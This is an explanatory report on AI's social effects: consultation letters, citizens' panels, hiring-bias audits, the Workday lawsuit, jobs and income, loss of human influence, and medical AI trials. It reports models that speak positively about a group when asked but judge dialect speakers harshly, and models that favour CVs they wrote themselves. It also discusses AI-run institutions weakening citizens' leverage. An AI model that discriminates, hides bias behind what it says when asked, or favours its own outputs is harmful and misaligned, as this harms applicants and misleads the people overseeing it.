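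Identity checks are the obvious defence against submissions in the names of people who don't exist or never agreed to them. This abuse predates today's chatbots. In 2021, the New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation were fake. Identity checks would have stopped many of those, but they wouldn't stop real residents from sending 90 extra letters a day. They could also silence a tenant who is afraid of her landlord, or an immigrant who doesn't want to give the government his name.

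Filtering out AI-written text would be worse. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written letters, an office receiving 450 such letters a day would discard about 22 of them. It would also reject letters from sincere residents who had used a chatbot to translate their thoughts, the people who benefit most from easier letter-writing.

The office could instead use AI to read citizens' input. Mentxaka and colleagues describe how models can summarise large volumes of it, translate it and identify points of agreement. They say this strengthens democracy only if the process is inclusive, transparent, open to challenge and connected to an actual decision. Their framework is conceptual, so it doesn't show how well such tools work in a real office.

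Unusual letters are the hard case for an AI model that sorts consultation responses. If 300 people object to closing a bus route and one of them mentions that the route serves the only stop with a wheelchair ramp, a model that sorts letters by their main point may file hers with the other 299. Staff could read a random sample from each group, but a sample of 30 out of 300 would miss her letter nine times out of ten. Asking the model to list every distinct fact would probably help more, and publishing that list would let her check whether her point was on it.

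### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' panel avoids the queue because the town invites residents at random instead of relying on whoever decides to write. It gives them information and time to discuss it, then asks for their conclusions. Sending the town 10,000 letters doesn't affect who is invited. If 30% of residents oppose a plan, a truly random panel of 100 will usually include between 21 and 39 opponents, which gives a far better estimate of opposition than counting letters.

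In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose matching the form of public participation in decisions about AI itself to the level of risk. They suggest comment periods and hearings for low-risk decisions, citizens' panels and workshops for medium-risk ones, and binding powers for affected groups, including a veto, for high-risk ones. They offer no evidence that the scheme works, and acknowledge that deliberation may cost more than some organisations can afford and that it is unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives.

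Panels also exclude people. Carers and shift workers are more likely to decline an invitation, so the people who attend may not be a random sample. Payment and childcare can reduce that problem, but only a larger panel makes a very small group likely to be included by chance. If 50 of a town's 20,000 residents depend on the wheelchair ramp, a random panel of 100 has about a 78% chance of including none of them. The town could use a panel to find out how widely residents share a concern, but it would still need open letters to hear about the ramp.

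## Unequal treatment of social groups by AI models

Structural inequality is disadvantage that ordinary rules and institutions reproduce even when nobody intends it. The town's officials don't want to harm the 50 residents who depend on the wheelchair ramp, but if they overlook them because the usual ways of consulting people rarely reach small groups, that is structural inequality. A more familiar example is a firm that recruits through its own staff. Employees recommend people they know, who mostly come from similar schools and neighbourhoods, so the workforce may have much the same backgrounds in twenty years even if no manager is prejudiced.

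General-purpose AI models learn from text written in societies that treat social groups unequally, and employers, lenders, landlords and schools can then use these models to make decisions. Audits have found bias against some groups in some models, no measurable bias in others, and sometimes bias in the opposite direction from what people expected.

### From training text to a decision

Unequal treatment starts with the training data. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) point out that web text contains stereotypes about speakers of African American English, including parodies of the dialect. A model that learns which words tend to occur together can also learn these stereotypes.

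A model can also treat groups unequally when its data doesn't state which group someone belongs to. Other details can act as proxies, meaning they partly reveal group membership. A graduation year suggests an applicant's age, and a long gap between jobs may reflect illness or childcare. An employer who deletes names and birth dates from CVs leaves most of these proxies in place.

Models also work better for some people than for others. The election chatbots, for example, left out more information in Spanish than in English. A model used to mark school essays could misread a pupil's dialect and give her a lower mark, even if it had no negative association with her group. Better comprehension wouldn't necessarily remove such associations, however. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models understood African American English better but had stronger negative associations with its speakers.

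People can use a model's output to decide who gets a job, a loan, a flat or a school place. Hofmann and colleagues cite research in which people whose voices sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get housing appointments in mostly White areas. An AI agent that answers rental enquiries could repeat that pattern, but this is conjecture. The evidence on credit is better, though it comes from older machine-learning systems. Fuster and colleagues found that these systems predicted default more accurately but widened disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more from the extra accuracy than others (cited in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

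A rejection can make the next one more likely. Someone who doesn't get a first job has less experience to put on her next application, and even a perfectly accurate model would count that against her.

### Two measures of fairness

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 60 are qualified, compared with 30 in group B. A screening tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

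| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| All applicants who pass | 52 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

The tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants and wrongly passes 10% of unqualified ones in each group, but it passes 52% of all applicants in group A and only 31% in group B. It is therefore fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means equal selection rates.

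Changing the tool to satisfy the second measure would make it fail the first. To pass 52 people from group B, it would have to pass at least 22 of that group's 70 unqualified applicants, or 31%, compared with 10% in group A. If it instead passed only 31 people from group A, it would have to reject at least 29 of the 60 qualified applicants there.

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *s* the share of qualified applicants who pass, and *e* the share of unqualified applicants who pass. The selection rate is *qs* + (1 − *q*)*e*. If *s* and *e* are the same for both groups, the selection rates differ by:

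(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) × (*s* − *e*) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

This is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the tool can't tell qualified people from unqualified ones.

The better measure depends partly on why the groups differ. If group B had worse schools, a tool with equal error rates passes that disadvantage on to the job market. Equal selection rates would prevent this, but would require treating equally qualified people differently. Error rates also depend on how employers measure who is "qualified". If they rely on past ratings from prejudiced managers, the error rates could look equal when they are not.

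Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a practice looks suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Here the ratio is 31/52, or about 60%. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, note that the 80% line comes from legal tradition and that no evidence shows it identifies unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. They also warn against relying on averages, because a tool with an average ratio of 85% may often fall below the line if its results vary a lot between uses. Three quarters of the results they reviewed had no estimate of variability.

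### Early audits of dialect and names

Most audits of language models control for qualifications by comparing people who are identical except for one detail, such as a name. This shows whether that detail changes the decision. But a model can pass such a test and still select two real groups at very different rates, because real applicants also differ in their schools, careers and other proxies for group membership.

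To test the effect of dialect alone, Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like. In one set, the texts were paired by meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the standard English speakers.

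When asked directly about African Americans, the models trained with human feedback gave only positive descriptions. GPT-4's top adjectives for African Americans included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but its top adjectives for speakers of African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers remove open racism because they know to look for it, but leave prejudice that never mentions race. The numbers are poor estimates of harm today because the models are now old and no real court decides a case on one tweet. The difference between how a model describes a group when asked and how it treats members of that group is still a good reason to test both.

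Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested how the name on a CV affects the score that three AI models give it for matching a job description. They used 80 names associated with Black or White men or women. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of the statistical tests, and women's names in 11%. These percentages don't show how often individual CVs with those names scored higher, or by how much.

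### What newer models do

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. For each model they created 24,024 pairs of applicants with the same education and work history, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, invited applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points.

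The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues attribute the change to post-training, but GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from before 2024, so the comparison between generations depends heavily on it. They also regard a gap in favour of Black or female applicants as unfair.

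Human recruiters are biased too. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found that applications with White names had a callback rate 1.6 percentage points higher. Most of the newer models had a smaller racial gap, so an employer who replaced biased recruiters with one of these models might well reduce discrimination based on names.

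The results for age are less encouraging. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open-weight models from different providers, each before and after post-training. In every test, a model chose between two job applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest race, gender and age. After post-training, the models were on average 3.6 points less likely to choose an older applicant, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. Gao and colleagues could not have detected this because both applicants in each of their pairs were the same age.

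Bone and colleagues then counted the applicants whom at least nine of the ten models chose less than half the time. The share of such applicants rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more often as post-training made them better at recognising which applicant's skills and experience fitted the job, rather than from prejudice. But the share was higher among older applicants (20.1%) than among younger ones (14.5%).

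Those figures don't measure the share of people who would find no work, because each applicant faced a single rival, and someone who loses to a strong candidate might beat the next one. If all ten models always agreed, about half of applicants would count as excluded, however fair the choices were. The models were also fairly small and saw lists of jobs and skills instead of full CVs.

Audit results also vary with the product and the test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), which audited Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini, found significant race or gender effects for some jobs and none for others. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that an audit's design can affect its result about as much as demographic bias does. An employer should therefore test the model it uses on its own instructions and jobs before trusting a published result.

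### AI-written applications and human reviewers

A screening model may also favour people based on how they wrote their applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models tend to prefer CVs they generated. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

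This could unintentionally disadvantage a social group, such as older applicants, if its members use AI less. An audit that only swapped names would miss the effect. The advantage would shrink if everyone used the same model, or if employers instructed their models to ignore writing style and the instruction worked.

People can adopt the bias of an AI system that advises them, which weakens the assurance employers often give that a person makes the final decision. In an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). This was the largest effect, and experienced recruiters who know the job may be harder to sway. Still, reviewers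 who see the recommendation first offer much less protection than those who judge some applications without it.

*BiasLab* adds a warning for managers who ask a chatbot whether to use AI in recruitment. The models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over automated hiring concerns Workday, a US company whose software handles job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race.

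The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. Disparate impact is about as close as US employment law comes to the idea of structural inequality. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined.

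On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state. Under the California precedent she applied, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim.

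In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the existing age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Much of the dispute is about evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert did not do so because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

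Workday's most substantial argument is that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. If that held for applicants generally, it would be good evidence that the features made little difference. But the comparison relies on the plaintiffs' own accounts, and people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected everywhere they applied.

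Workday also says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each one configures the features and makes its own decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether the applicants faced one common practice or thousands of separate ones. The disputed features are specialised recruiting tools, but companies that build such tools on general-purpose models could face the same question.

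### Where AI narrows gaps

AI can also reduce differences between people. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant also improved agents' English, especially for those working outside the United States.

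Noy and Zhang (2023) ran an experiment in which 453 professionals did short writing tasks. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40%, raised the quality of the work by 18%, and narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers.

AI help with writing may matter more to people who write in a second language than a small bias in a screening model. An accountant who has recently immigrated, for example, can now send a fluent cover letter. Fluent writing was never a good guide to whether a candidate could keep accounts, though selection committees may regret that they can no longer learn much from it.

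Both studies measured gaps between stronger and weaker individual workers, so they don't show that AI narrows gaps between social groups. A group with worse internet access, or whose language the model handles badly, could fall further behind. Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee higher pay.

### Local bias and systemic bias

Suppose ten employers each invite 25% of White applicants to interview. In one case, one employer has a prejudiced manager who invites only 5% of equally qualified Black applicants, and the other nine treat everyone alike. In the other case, all ten use the same model and invite 23% of equally qualified Black applicants. The average gap is 2 percentage points in both cases.

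The manager does more harm to each person he judges, but his bias affects only one employer. A rejected applicant can try nine fair employers, and an auditor would need only about 50 applicants from each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Detecting a 2-point gap at one of the other ten employers would take about 7,000 applicants from each group, which few employers have. Pooling data from all ten would make the gap much easier to detect.

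Kline and colleagues found that human discrimination varied widely between companies, so many applicants could apply to a fairer one. A model's bias becomes systemic when many organisations rely on that model for important decisions, or when different models share the same bias. Bone and colleagues' results on age suggest that buying from a different provider may not be enough to avoid the bias. They propose that regulators run standard tests across employers to measure how similar their biases are, and that companies use more varied data in post-training.

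A bias can also stay local even when the model is widely used. If one hospital instructs its model to reject anyone with a two-year career gap, the instruction will disadvantage many mothers who apply there, but it won't affect applicants to other hospitals. The hospital can fix the problem by deleting the instruction. But if it is the only large employer in the area, a nurse who can't move away has no more choice than if every hospital used the same instruction.

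## Jobs, income and control over AI

General-purpose AI can change how a society divides its income even where it does not discriminate against anyone. An employer can screen applicants fairly and still hire fewer of them because AI does part of the work. AI may automate some tasks and raise output in others, shift income from wages to capital, and favour the people, firms and countries with access to the best models. Some researchers also fear that governments will listen less to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need.

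### How automation changes labour's share

Labour's share is the part of the income from production that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of machines, software and buildings. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains changes in labour's share by treating production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. When machines take over a task, labour's share falls. But production also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more and employers may need more people for the remaining tasks. New technology can also create new tasks for people, which raises labour's share.

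Suppose a translation agency spends £100,000 a month on ten equally expensive tasks. People do eight and software does two. Then AI takes over two of the human tasks at half the cost. Wage rates stay the same, and competition keeps the agency's prices equal to its costs.

| | Wages | Software and AI | Total | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £80,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 | 80% |
| AI does two more tasks at half the cost | £60,000 | £30,000 | £90,000 | 67% |
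| The same, with a third more translations | £80,000 | £40,000 | £120,000 | 67% |
| The original volume, with one new human task | £70,000 | £30,000 | £100,000 | 70% |
| AI does two more tasks at 90% of the cost | £60,000 | £38,000 | £98,000 | 61% |

Extra demand can bring back all the lost wages without restoring labour's share. The demand response would also have to be very strong, with customers buying a third more translations after a 10% price cut. A new human task, such as adapting texts to local law, restores a little of labour's share.

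In the last row, the agency replaces just as many workers but saves almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for inventions that displace workers without making production much cheaper. An AI provider with few competitors could cause this by charging nearly as much as the workers cost.

The example covers one firm, and displaced translators may find better work elsewhere. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) describes the same opposing forces in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) and concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

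### Fewer young people hired

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from a fixed set of firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into fifths.

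They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

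The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not quit or lose their jobs more often than before. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, not to help them do the tasks. That pattern is the study's best sign that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general downturn in office work would produce it.

Other results make AI's effect harder to isolate. The occupations most exposed to AI had an unusual boom during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, so about 17 points need another explanation.

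Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. Graduates could have been having trouble for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling, or AI could be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that interest rates and remote work made little difference, but they discuss a rival analysis of online profiles and job adverts in which remote work explained much of the pattern. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a national survey, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

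*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work than in other occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

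The French results link the fall in hiring to the type of occupation, but other shocks could have affected the same occupations. The comparison between firms could also miss jobs that AI replaced, because firms choose whether to use AI. If growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide those losses.

By contrast, Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people leave or lose jobs, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could most easily replace people. If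 AI were the main cause, the second group should have had the larger fall.

Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. He also told CityNews Toronto that tariffs and changes in immigration make AI's effect hard to separate. The study is good evidence against a large, general effect so far, but these other changes could hide a smaller one. The 15 to 29 age group is also so wide that it could dilute an effect on new graduates.

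The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US published the largest figure in November 2026. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

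This method can detect a change but can't identify its cause. The shortfall also depends heavily on the assumed path. Spread over the seven years since 2019, it comes to a little over 200,000 jobs a year, so there would be no shortfall if white-collar employment had been going to grow by that much less each year anyway. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

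A fall in hiring could do lasting damage, though it attracts less attention than layoffs because nobody can identify the graduates who would have been hired. AI assistance helped the least experienced customer-support agents most, but those agents already had jobs. If employers automate the simple tasks that beginners learn from, they may have fewer experienced workers to recruit in ten years.

### Pay and profits

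Labour's share can also fall through lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between occupations more and less exposed to AI, though their data leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that occupations with high AI use had 6.7% lower real wage growth after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The study compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured AI use from records of what people ask Claude to do. The wage effect was largest for low earners and absent for the highest earners.

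Their employer, the investment firm Apollo, interprets this as companies keeping the gains from AI. But the method assumes that pay in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Low-paid Americans got unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown could be a return to normal.

The available figures also do not show whether labour's share of income is rising or falling. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry produces has tended to rise. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) describes the same pattern across US finance, information and business services. Neither source shows whether average pay has risen enough to keep labour's share constant. If employment in an industry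 falls by 5% and the value of its output rises by 5%, for example, average pay has to rise by more than 10%.

Firms' own forecasts also differ. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that they expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. In a Banque de France (2026) survey of firms in 12 euro-area countries, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Both forecasts can be true if firms that use AI well take business from their rivals.

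### A few providers

How much of the gain goes to AI providers depends on competition between them. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three companies alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

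The market can change quickly. By Menlo's count, OpenAI had half of it in 2023. Open-weight models also limit prices, because a customer who finds a provider too expensive can run one instead if it is good enough for the job.

Control over computing power may last longer. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned 80% of the computing power in their sample of AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019. Universities and public agencies therefore have less opportunity to build models that rival the best ones, or to study such models on equal terms with the companies. The outcome in the last row of the translation agency example also becomes more likely, because a new provider needs computing power to train and run its model before it can undercut the others.

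### Countries that buy AI and countries that sell it

Pilz and colleagues also found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample and China about 15%. The sample covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. Governments of other countries have to rent capacity abroad, on terms that others can change. In January 2025, for example, the US government announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, then withdrew the rule in May before it took effect.

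Fewer people also use AI in countries whose main languages have little digital text to train on. Misra and colleagues, in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), found that the share of people using AI in these countries was about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been, after allowing for income and other differences. They suspect that models work less well in those languages, though other differences between the countries could also contribute. The gap may widen even within rich regions. In the euro-area survey, the Banque de France found that countries whose firms had invested more in AI also tended to have firms that planned to invest more.

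The task framework shows how this could affect income. Suppose a call centre in Manila earns $100 an hour from an American retailer and pays most of it in wages. If the retailer switches to an AI service from California for $50, it saves $50 and the provider earns $50, while Manila loses the whole $100. The Philippine government also loses the tax on those wages and cannot easily tax the Californian provider.

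Poorer countries could also gain a great deal. A rural school with no physics teacher benefits more from a good AI tutor than a school with three, and it can use the tutor without owning a data centre. Whether the benefits outweigh the losses will depend partly on bargaining power. A country of five million people can hardly persuade a provider to improve its language coverage or lower its prices, but several countries that buy together might. Governments whose own services already run on the provider's model will find it harder to refuse its terms.

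### If governments no longer need their citizens

If AI replaced enough human work, it could also affect how governments treat their citizens. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes and their labour.
2. AI could provide much of that revenue and labour instead.
3. A government that needs its citizens less has less reason to respond to them.
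4. Elections, courts and other checks would not fully make up for the loss.

History gives some support to the claim that rulers respond to people they need. Charles I of England governed for eleven years without a parliament, then called one in 1640 because he needed money for a war. Rulers can depend on people's labour as much as on their money. In March 1920, rebels seized Berlin and declared a new government, but civil servants refused to carry out their orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems had run the ministries, the rebels might have needed only access to those systems to have their orders carried out.

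AI is still far from replacing citizens on that scale. Total employment in the US payroll data grew, and even the most pessimistic of the four studies concerns less than 5% of white-collar jobs. But governments rely heavily on taxing income from work. Income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

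*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they have always needed people to keep them running. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans the result. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another, for example if companies that have replaced their workers use the profits to lobby against regulation. Competition discourages holding back, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. The paper is theoretical and does not measure whether any of this has begun.

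### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the danger to the "resource curse". A government funded by oil can pay its police and officials without raising taxes from the public, so it has less need to bargain with the public. The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences.

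Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s. During that decade, many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep the profits.

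If they are right, who receives the income matters more than how much there is. Profits from AI now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A state that hosts such companies would come to depend on them, and the companies might use that influence for their own benefit. A state that only buys AI would get no windfall and would have fewer wages to tax.

There is also more evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive than that it causes democracies to fail. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. But oil states still need people to teach, nurse and build. Sufficiently capable AI and robots could do much of that work too, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger.

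Laura Paler's experiment in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) supports one step in the argument more directly. She randomly led people in an Indonesian district to think of the local budget either as their own taxes or as a windfall. Those who thought of it as taxes were more willing to monitor how officials spent it. The experiment tested what citizens demand, but not how a government behaves when it no longer needs its citizens.

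### Votes, courts and taxes

Most pensioners no longer work, but they still have political influence. Few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because they vote in large numbers. Courts also protect people who have never paid income tax. Legal rights and elections could therefore keep governments accountable even if most people's labour lost its market value.

Votes and court judgements take effect only if officials carry them out. When a minister ignores a court, citizens rely on police officers, clerks and soldiers who might refuse the minister's orders. If AI systems did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whether their developers and owners had made them obey the law or the minister. Pensioners are also protected by the support of working people, who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if nearly all of them, like pensioners, no longer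 worked for their income.

The loss of tax revenue is easier to fix. If the government takes 30% of wages, automation at the translation agency cuts its revenue from £24,000 a month to £18,000. A 20% tax on the £30,000 that now goes to software and AI would replace the missing £6,000, though it would be harder to collect if the provider were abroad. But the government would then rely more on a few companies and less on workers for revenue, which would make its finances more like those of an oil state. It could limit this risk by giving citizens a legal claim to the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and politicians who try to reduce it face angry voters.

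Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would prioritise full employment over cash payments. He proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, and argues that people with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions (Irwin and Brown summarise his essay). His economic case also bears on the political argument, because people who live on a dividend can vote against a government that cuts it but can't strike as nurses and teachers can.

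## Errors, bias and dependence in healthcare

Some of the best evidence on AI in ordinary use comes from medicine, because doctors can randomly assign patients to a screening programme with or without AI. Economists can't run a similar trial on a whole economy. Much of the medical evidence is favourable. Good results encourage hospitals to adopt AI, so any remaining fault reaches more patients.

### A trial with 105,934 women

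In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with AI-supported reading in 105,934 randomly assigned women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, with the software's help in spotting cancers.

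Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI support also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That 12% difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to show that AI support was unlikely to be more than 20% worse, and it did. It would take many more years to learn whether fewer women die.

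The Swedish software only reads mammograms, whereas general-purpose models can attempt almost any medical question. However, most of the evidence on these models comes from written cases.

### Simulated patients

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, runs on general-purpose models. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results that Microsoft published in October 2026 on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of the cases, while doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

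*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient. The system then asks questions or orders tests, and a second model with access to the full case file reveals only what the system requested. MAI-DxO makes one model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

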